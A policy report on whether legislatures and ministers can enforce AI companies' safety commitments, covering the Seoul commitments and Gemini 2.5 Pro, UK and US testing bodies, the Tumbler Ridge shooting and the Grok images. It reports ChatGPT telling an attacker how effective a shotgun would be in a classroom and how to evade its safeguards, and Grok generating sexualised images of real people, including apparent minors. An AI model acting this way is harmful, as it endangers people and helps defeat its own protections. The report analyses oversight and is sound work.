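# Parliamentary and ministerial oversight of AI safety: what law and procurement can enforce

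## What makes a safety commitment enforceable

Legislators and government ministers oversee AI safety by working to make AI companies test their models, disclose the results, and hold back systems they cannot make safe. Most of the commitments companies have made on these points since 2023 are voluntary public promises, which no court or regulator can enforce as such. A few jurisdictions have since turned some of them into law. This gives the government a legal power to use when a company breaks its commitment, where otherwise it could only complain.

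"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the few firms that develop them. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) listed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, but by October of that year British government testers were already working on Gemini 4 Argon. A law on frontier AI therefore needs a definition that still applies after current models are replaced.

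### What companies have promised

Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the US Commerce Department and to follow government guidelines on testing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies also agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Six months later, nobody outside government could tell whether they had kept that promise. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had seen press reports that they had not. It asked ministers to say which models had been tested and to name any developer that had refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised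 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

In the latest large promise, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord says it may one day make sense to write these steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the accord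 is "morally binding" until then and the companies "have to self-police".

### The government testers

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models, and neither body can order a company to do anything.

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a separate authority. Its founding document, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It does have technical skill and, under voluntary agreements, early access to models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI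 with finding multiple vulnerabilities, and its American counterpart with none, in the documents they issued with three of their 2026 models.

AISI's early access to new models turned out to be fragile. In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, which would mean an Act of Parliament defining its powers. He said he had seen no reason to, since its access to unreleased models was unparalleled (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September the White House asked the frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days before access returned, and point out that AISI could not have compelled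 it without new legislation. It is unclear how much access AISI lost during that time. Ministers never confirmed a general loss, though The Indian Express, in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, cites an AISI letter saying that no organisation outside the US had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called in July for a regulator able to compel access and set conditions for release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The British government could have invoked such a power in September, but this would not have settled what an American company does when Britain orders something the US government has asked it not to do.

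The American body sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it tasks that included making "voluntary agreements" with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

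The center signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by the time Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. It describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements". But nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the testing, as Transformer observed in July, and the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June. In November the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent head, reported informally to a White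 House office and had a budget of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, or closer to a sixth by Transformer's count.

### Five questions

The answers to five questions determine if a government can enforce a commitment, whether it appears in a press release or an Act of Parliament.

1. What exactly does the commitment require?
2. Who is the duty-holder (the person or company on whom the obligation falls), and is it within the state's legal reach?
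3. How does the state learn of a breach?
4. Who decides that there was one?
5. What sanction follows, whether a fine, an order, exclusion from a market or the loss of a contract?

Larkfield, an invented company, has its headquarters in California and a sales office in London. It promises the British government that it will publish a test report on each new model before release. In March it opens a new model to paying customers under the label "preview". The two-page report comes out in May and leaves out a test in which the model helped plan a cyberattack.

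If the text defines neither "release" nor "report", nobody can tell whether Larkfield has broken its promise. Larkfield will defensibly answer that a preview is not a release and that two pages are a report. Compliance is even harder to judge when outsiders cannot read the text. The US government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

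Tighter wording would not solve the problem of Larkfield's location, because the people who ran the tests and chose the launch date work in California. If the duty falls on the London office, that office can truthfully say it never had the results. If it falls on the parent company, Britain's ability to collect a fine depends in practice on Larkfield's British assets and its wish to keep selling in Britain.

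Anyone can see that the report was late, but nothing public shows that the test is missing. A government that relies on what Larkfield chooses to publish would not find out. It would need its own testers, an employee willing to talk, a power to demand the company's records, or incident reporting, which is a duty to tell an authority when a system has caused or nearly caused serious harm.

A court or regulator must also have the authority to decide whether the commitment was broken. Without one, a minister can announce that Larkfield broke its word and Larkfield can deny it, but neither statement has legal force. Even a regulator with that authority may be able to do no more than publish its finding against Larkfield. A small fine is little better, because Larkfield still profits from breaking the commitment if two months' lead over competitors earns more than the fine costs.

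The White House accord shows that a good answer to one question does not make up for a missing answer to another. Its duty-holders are well within American reach, whereas most frontier developers are not well within Britain's. But it sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the external auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The auditors report to the company's own board. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those dates improve the answer to the first question but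 do not change the answer to the fifth.

### What legislatures can do

An Act, also called primary legislation, is a legislature's strongest tool because it can create a new duty and attach a sanction to it. Acts usually leave the detail to secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers an Act gives them. This arrangement is attractive for AI because a technical threshold can become outdated faster than a parliament can amend an Act. But secondary legislation receives weaker scrutiny. The British Parliament can approve or reject most secondary legislation but cannot normally amend it, and the House of Commons last rejected a piece of it in 1979.

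Legislatures also control spending, and therefore the size of any testing body. They can question ministers too, which creates no duty for any company but can put the state of the law on the record. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. He named one set of conditions, on automated decision-making, in a 2025 Act, and said that regulators elsewhere mostly check compliance after release. He did not dispute her statement that Britain had no prior-approval regime for AI like the one it has for medicines.

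British select committees have little power to make company witnesses appear. A select committee is a group of MPs that examines a subject or department and publishes recommendations. It can formally summon people, but the Commons has no working penalty for those who stay away, and a chief executive who lives abroad can ignore the summons. Mark Zuckerberg declined repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018. In the United States, by contrast, defying a congressional subpoena is a crime. The British government customarily replies to a select committee's recommendations but need not accept them.

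### What ministers can do

Ministers can make rules under existing Acts, issue directions where an Act allows it, grant or refuse licences, buy or decline to buy, and persuade. Only persuasion is always available. A minister needs no legal authority to ask a company for something, because any citizen may do the same, but the company may lawfully refuse. A minister who orders a company to do something, or penalises it for refusing, interferes with its legal rights, and courts in countries under the rule of law will strike the order down unless some law supports it. In 1952, the US Supreme Court undid President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because Congress had given him no such power.

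In a speech on October 12, 2026, for example, Narayan told companies that could not adequately control a system's risks, "do not release the system". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro reported both statements in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The same minister's department had used legal powers elsewhere. Under the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet platforms, the Secretary of State made encouraging suicide or self-harm a priority offence without needing a new Act. Platforms must therefore look for such content as well as respond to complaints. But some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, so ministers had to ask Parliament for a further power to cover them, in the Crime and Policing Bill.

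In June 2026 a US executive order provided for a voluntary government preview of advanced models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that ten days later the government issued a binding directive on Anthropic's advanced models. It could do so because the Commerce Department already had export-control powers, which let a government forbid or license the transfer of technology to foreign persons.

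Where such a power is missing, parliamentary and presidential systems differ in how easily a government can get it. In Britain and Canada, ministers sit in the legislature and normally lead its majority, so a government that wants a new power can usually get one, and can even add it to a bill already in progress. British ministers plan to do that with a cyber security bill, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain has no general AI law mainly because successive governments have not introduced one. Backbenchers can introduce their own bills, such as Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposal to prohibit superintelligence, but these rarely pass without government support, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes.

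An American president cannot introduce a bill, and may face a Congress that will not pass one. On his own, he can instruct his agencies and use existing statutes. Trump's September order on vocabulary illustrates the limits of this power. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in their communications, websites and non-statutory documents, but requires no change to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. These limits are one reason American administrations use old powers, such as export control, to deal with new problems. South Korea also has a presidential system, but its constitution lets the executive introduce bills.

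### How a promise can gain legal force indirectly

A promise that is not enforceable in itself may still have legal consequences under another body of law. The most direct way is a contract. If Larkfield's undertaking to publish test reports is a term of its agreement to supply a ministry, the ministry can withhold payment, terminate or sue, though the term protects only the customer who negotiated it. A statute can also make a promise binding. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states which risks the company tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches them. An Act can require a company to write its own framework and follow it, and set penalties for failing to do so.

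The remaining way to enforce a safety commitment is through the law on misleading statements. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data. The settlement included no fine but placed Facebook under an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Commission accused it of violating that order. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. Investors have a similar claim under securities law if a company's false statement about its safety practices was important enough to affect the value of their shares.

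Narayan also told the committee that injured people could seek compensation through contract law or tort, the law of civil wrongs. A broken promise might serve as evidence in such a case, because the claimant could argue that a careful developer would have run the test the company publicly promised to run.

None of this law was designed for AI safety, which limits its use in enforcing safety commitments. A consumer authority has to prove that a statement misled customers, which is hard when the statement was a vague aspiration or customers never read it. People harmed by a model they never used may have no claim under consumer law. And because liability depends on what a company has said about itself, Larkfield could reduce its exposure by promising less instead of testing more.

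## The Seoul commitments and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

On August 29, 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI division, of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and 15 other companies had signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The text of the commitments, the dates and most of Google's answers are public, so outsiders can check the accusation.

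### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. In the first four, a company commits to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before it deploys them (I), set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable (II), explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds (III), and not develop or deploy a model if it cannot do so (IV). In paragraphs V and VI, it commits to keep improving these methods and to assign people and money to them.

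In the introduction, each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency about the first six paragraphs, with two exceptions. A company may hold back information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text names nobody other than the company to judge whether an exception applies. The company should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so paragraph VII does not oblige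 Google to show anything to Britain in particular.

In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the week of the summit, pointed out that a company can keep this promise without arranging any outside assessment, as long as it says so. The exceptions in paragraph VII do not cover paragraph VIII.

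The document defines "frontier AI" and "home governments". It does not define "deploy", and it sets no date for reporting on any particular model.

### The release and the late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a model card, a developer's summary of a model's capabilities and safety tests, was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card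 was missing because the release was experimental, and that Google would publish one at the production launch.

Google published the model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added a 17-page document with test results. In that document, Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google published further technical reports up to June, none of which named the testers, according to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

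On July 2 an MP asked the Science Secretary in a written question what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the July 7 reply from Feryal Clark, a junior minister. Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", that AISI was in continuing discussions with developers including Google DeepMind, and that the government welcomed Google's latest framework. Clark gave no assessment and did not mention whether AISI had tested the model, although AISI is part of Clark's department and must have known.

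PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, then organised the open letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The signatories, who included Baroness Chakrabarti and the former defence secretary Lord Browne, wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their testing. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) sets out these demands.

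In response, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and three private testing organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But AISI had received it only after the release on March 25.

### The alleged breaches

The complaint about the late report drew the most attention. Google's defence, like Larkfield's, was that an experimental release is not yet a launch, which is hard to accept for a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Google had a better defence in the wording, because a promise to "publicly report" capabilities does not say when, so a company that reports after three weeks has still kept it. Most readers would assume that a safety report is due when the public gets the model, and the letter relied on that assumption. Google's 2023 pledge to the White House, to publish reports on significant new models, also sets no deadline.

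PauseAI argued that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, the promise to assess risks before deployment, because its first safety report came almost a month late and did not mention outside testing. PauseAI did not allege a breach of the paragraph's wording. Google replied that it had run its own tests before release and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Its own pre-release tests would satisfy paragraph I if they happened as described, but nobody outside Google can verify that. The claim about outside testing is weaker, since any test that AISI began after March 25 could not have informed the decision to release. However, paragraph I says only that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to Google.

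The letter did allege a breach of paragraph VIII, and this is its strongest charge. The duty to explain outsiders' involvement is fairly clear, and Google could have met it in one sentence, even by writing that no government had tested the model. Instead it left a direct question unanswered in April and identified its testers only in August. In its reply to the letter, Google said in general terms that it was fulfilling its public commitments, but did not address this paragraph. Google could argue that paragraph VIII has no deadline either, or that mentioning unnamed "external testers" on April 28 was explanation enough, but neither argument explains why it could not answer the question.

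Other signatories had done as badly or worse. When the letter appeared, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI released Deep Research in February and published its report on the tool 22 days late. It declined to write one for GPT-4.1 because that was "not a frontier model". This reason has some basis in the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had picked Google because it was close by.

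### Where enforcement stopped

The first of the five questions is what exactly the commitment requires, and it has a usable answer for paragraph VIII but a poor one for the rest. The second question was easier than usual for Britain because the division that built the model has its headquarters in London. As for how the state learns of a breach, AISI knew when it had received the model, and the public found out from a magazine five months after the release.

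Enforcement stopped at the fourth question because nobody, including AISI, had the authority to decide whether Google had broken its commitments. The minister could have given an opinion but chose not to, and a court would have had no legal duty to enforce against Google. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same point about voluntary commitments in general: there is no forum in which AI companies must justify their safety decisions. Without a finding of breach, no sanction could follow, and Google faced only bad publicity.

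Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke that December in a Westminster Hall debate on AI, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

### What Google changed

Google's reporting on outside testers improved. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it announced that it had given AISI early access. The following month, on a page announcing a wider partnership with AISI, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the model's testers. These disclosures are roughly what paragraph VIII asks for. There is no way to tell whether the letter prompted them, since Google never conceded that it had done anything wrong.

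Google's own rules changed less. It published a third version of its safety framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*) and version 3.1 in April 2026. The 2026 text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google much the same discretion as the Seoul text did. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed version 3.1's tighter security standard but called the new governance section thin and found little external accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

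AISI's work on Gemini 4 Argon shows that its access to Google's models has continued into the current generation. Google could end that access, or stop naming its testers, without breaking any rule that Britain can enforce.

### How companies score against their promises

Several groups have checked more widely whether companies kept their promises. The simplest test is whether signatories published a safety framework at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 published policies among 20 signatories, four of which joined after the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) accordingly lists eight companies that broke the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six, leaving out IBM and Samsung, which published documents that METR (2025) describes as similar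 to frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French research group SaferAI, then scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Google DeepMind got 20%, partly because of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only what the documents promise, not whether companies do it. SaferAI had also helped write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.

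Google looks much better in a study of what companies did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House pledges of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83%, Google at 77% and Apple at 13%. Eleven companies showed no public evidence of meeting the pledge to protect their model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

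These figures measure disclosure as much as compliance. A company got a zero for a promise it kept but did not disclose, and companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Two researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on 76% of the judgements before discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague pledges. The evidence ends in December 2024, so the Gemini 2.5 Pro episode did not affect Google's score.

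The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they are open about the changes and the reasons. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared the changes between successive versions of seven companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of those changes. For 64% of the material changes, a reader could not learn from the company's account which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general subject counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were more likely to leave a change unannounced if it weakened a commitment than if it strengthened one.

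Google's September 2025 revision weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments and strengthened seven. Its most recent revision, in April 2026, weakened, removed or relocated six and strengthened ten. Between the two, the share of unannounced changes fell from 75% to 48% on the strict test. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, which is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul. Language models did most of Zhu's coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models' labels also differed fairly often on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

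The most serious finding concerns paragraph IV, in which companies promised to hold back any model they cannot make safe. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and its panel included prominent researchers who share that concern. The grades, including Google DeepMind's C, therefore depend partly on the reviewers' outlook. It is easier to check whether a pause commitment has become weaker, because the old and new texts are both public.

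### The case for voluntary commitments

The best argument for the Seoul commitments is how quickly governments secured them. Sixteen companies from several continents signed six months after the Bletchley summit, while Britain still has no general AI law. Twelve companies then published safety frameworks, and legislators in California and Europe have since built legal duties around such documents. The parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise, rather than just of carelessness, because it had signed the commitments.

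Flexibility has also been useful, up to a point. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach across several legal systems. A statute written in 2024 might have required tests that are now obsolete. A rule that every safety report must appear on release day could push staff to rush the evaluations. That is a fair objection to the strictest reading of Google's commitment, but it does not justify leaving the date open altogether. Flexibility also allowed companies to loosen their pause commitments without asking anyone.

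Whether a legal duty would improve access is harder to settle. AISI tests unreleased models although no British law entitles it to, and a company compelled to give access might provide only the minimum and send its lawyers to the meetings. But voluntary access has often been minimal too. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four big developers that had agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley had not yet provided it. Google had shared an early Gemini model, but with its safety filters switched on, which limits what testers can learn about the underlying model. It then gave AISI no access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but gave early access again for Gemini 3.

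On this record, companies keep voluntary commitments best when doing so requires little sacrifice. Naming three testing firms required almost none from Google, which began to do so once the omission had become embarrassing. A company that holds back a finished model could lose its place in the market, and the leading developers have been giving themselves more discretion over when to do so.

Clearer wording would have helped even without a law. The Seoul text could have defined "deployment" and set a date for the report. Google would then have had to keep the promise, break it openly or refuse to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence counts as compliance and require companies to report on it, for instance after six months. The Paris Call, which ten companies signed in November 2026, also sets no deadlines.

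## How ministers responded to the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Grok images

Early in 2026, ministers in Canada and Britain each confronted an AI company over harm that had already happened. In Canada, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had banned a user over violent chats but had not told the police, and no statute required it to. In Britain, the chatbot Grok was undressing real people in pictures on the social network X, which the Online Safety Act already covered. Both companies announced changes within weeks, but only Britain had a regulator with the power to check them.

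### OpenAI's decision not to tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and wounded 25 others before killing herself. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account months earlier over posts that included scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI confirmed it had banned the account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. An automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had examined it, according to Bruno (2026) in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* They did not refer it to the police because they saw no credible or imminent plan, OpenAI's own threshold for a referral. The attacker got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI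 contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

Canadian privacy law left OpenAI to decide whether to alert the authorities. Under that law, a company "may" disclose personal information to them if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, according to Global News. Disclosure was not required, so ministers had no breach to punish.

A stricter rule is hard to write. Bruno, a cybersecurity expert, argues that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He objects to the existing arrangement because the public cannot tell whether a company's safety system works when the company keeps its threshold for reporting private.

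### What ministers demanded and what OpenAI promised

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on February 24, though legally this was only an invitation. The ministers for public safety, justice and culture joined him in asking the company to explain its safety procedures and how it decides when to alert the police. They had also expected it to bring "concrete solutions", according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?* OpenAI brought none and said it would return with proposals. The next day the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes did not come very quickly, the government would make them itself.

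When Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March, the company also promised a report on the systems it was developing to identify high-risk offenders, a direct point of contact with the RCMP, and protocols for sending people in distress to local services, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*. In a letter to ministers, OpenAI said that under its revised referral rule, it would now report the attacker's account to the police. That change matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong in June 2025, but it is a company rule that OpenAI can change again without outside approval.

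Solomon wanted the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body, to examine OpenAI's protocols. Early in April he said the institute had gained access to all of them, but on April 30 he said it was still working out "exactly what they're going to get" and that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms. He added that the government had to see the material before it could regulate. Ministers were in a weak position because they were waiting for information that OpenAI had no legal duty to hand over.

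### Canada's lapsed AI bill and its successor

Canada had already tried to pass a general AI law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and notify a minister if using one caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so critics complained that MPs could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate.

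AIDA was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. The Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request that day, which ended the session and every government bill that had not passed, including AIDA and C-63, an online harms bill. Mark Carney, who won the election that April, did not reintroduce AIDA, and Solomon, his AI minister, favoured lighter regulation.

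AIDA would probably not have changed what happened at Tumbler Ridge. The government had not expected AIDA's duties to apply before 2025, and it would first have had to write the regulations. Even in force, AIDA would have required OpenAI to warn a minister, not the police. OpenAI would still have made the first judgement about whether harm was "likely", and in June 2025 it had already judged that this user posed no imminent threat.

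The closest thing to a successor is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026. On April 30 the government had still not decided whether the bill would cover chatbots. As introduced, the bill gives the companies behind chatbots a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk that a chatbot communicates harmful content, including encouragement of violence, have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, and publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. A new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details, in paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

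Neither Bruno nor the Canadian Press reports on the bill mention a duty to tell the police about a dangerous user. The crisis protocol Bruno describes would interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. If the bill requires nothing more, the choice of whether to tell the police would still be OpenAI's, as it was in June 2025.

None of this was law by September 29, when Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety during the session. He was responding to a new Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had described to the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had told her how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wanted the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies to account. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor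 at Thompson Rivers University, agreed that the Code needs no change. He expected Bill C-34 to pass and to make such cases easier to argue, because it would establish what AI companies are legally responsible for. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reports both views.

Without waiting for Ottawa to act, the province sued OpenAI in California on September 21, alleging that the company should have alerted law enforcement. Families and survivors have also brought claims. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

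### The Grok images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and website, and an account on X that users can address in public posts. In late December 2025, X users were replying to photographs of real people by asking Grok to undress them, and Grok was posting the resulting images publicly.

The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week up to January 1, 2026. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model estimated the ages, and not every bikini picture is illegal, so these figures show the scale of the practice better than the number of offences. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital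 Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time. It also restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall objected that Grok would still make sexualised images for anyone willing to pay. She called for Ofcom to set out its next steps in "days not weeks" and reminded X that the law allows a service to be blocked in Britain (NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reprints her statement). Kendall could press Ofcom to move faster but could not direct the case, because the Online Safety Act leaves enforcement to the regulator.

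Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Two days later X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Ofcom (2026) called this "a welcome development" and kept the investigation open.

Sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime in Britain, but creating one of an adult was not. Parliament had passed an offence covering creation in 2025, but ministers still had to bring it into force. They did so on February 6.

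### How the Online Safety Act works

The Act places its duties on the provider of a service, which for X is an Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company. The Act covers a foreign provider if its service has sufficient links with the United Kingdom. The provider must assess the risk that British users will encounter illegal content, and must update the assessment before it makes a significant change to the service. It must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It must also remove illegal content swiftly once it learns the content is there.

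These duties concern a platform's systems, so to establish a breach Ofcom has to show that the company assessed the risk badly or took inadequate steps to deal with it. A single illegal picture on X is not enough, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to delete. In this case it can ask, for instance, whether X updated its risk assessment before giving users the image tool.

To find out, Ofcom can demand information under section 100 of the Act. Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that a company may have to generate data it does not hold, and that some providers may have to let Ofcom watch their systems and algorithms operate remotely in real time. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager, who commits a crime if the company breaks the information rules and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent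 it.

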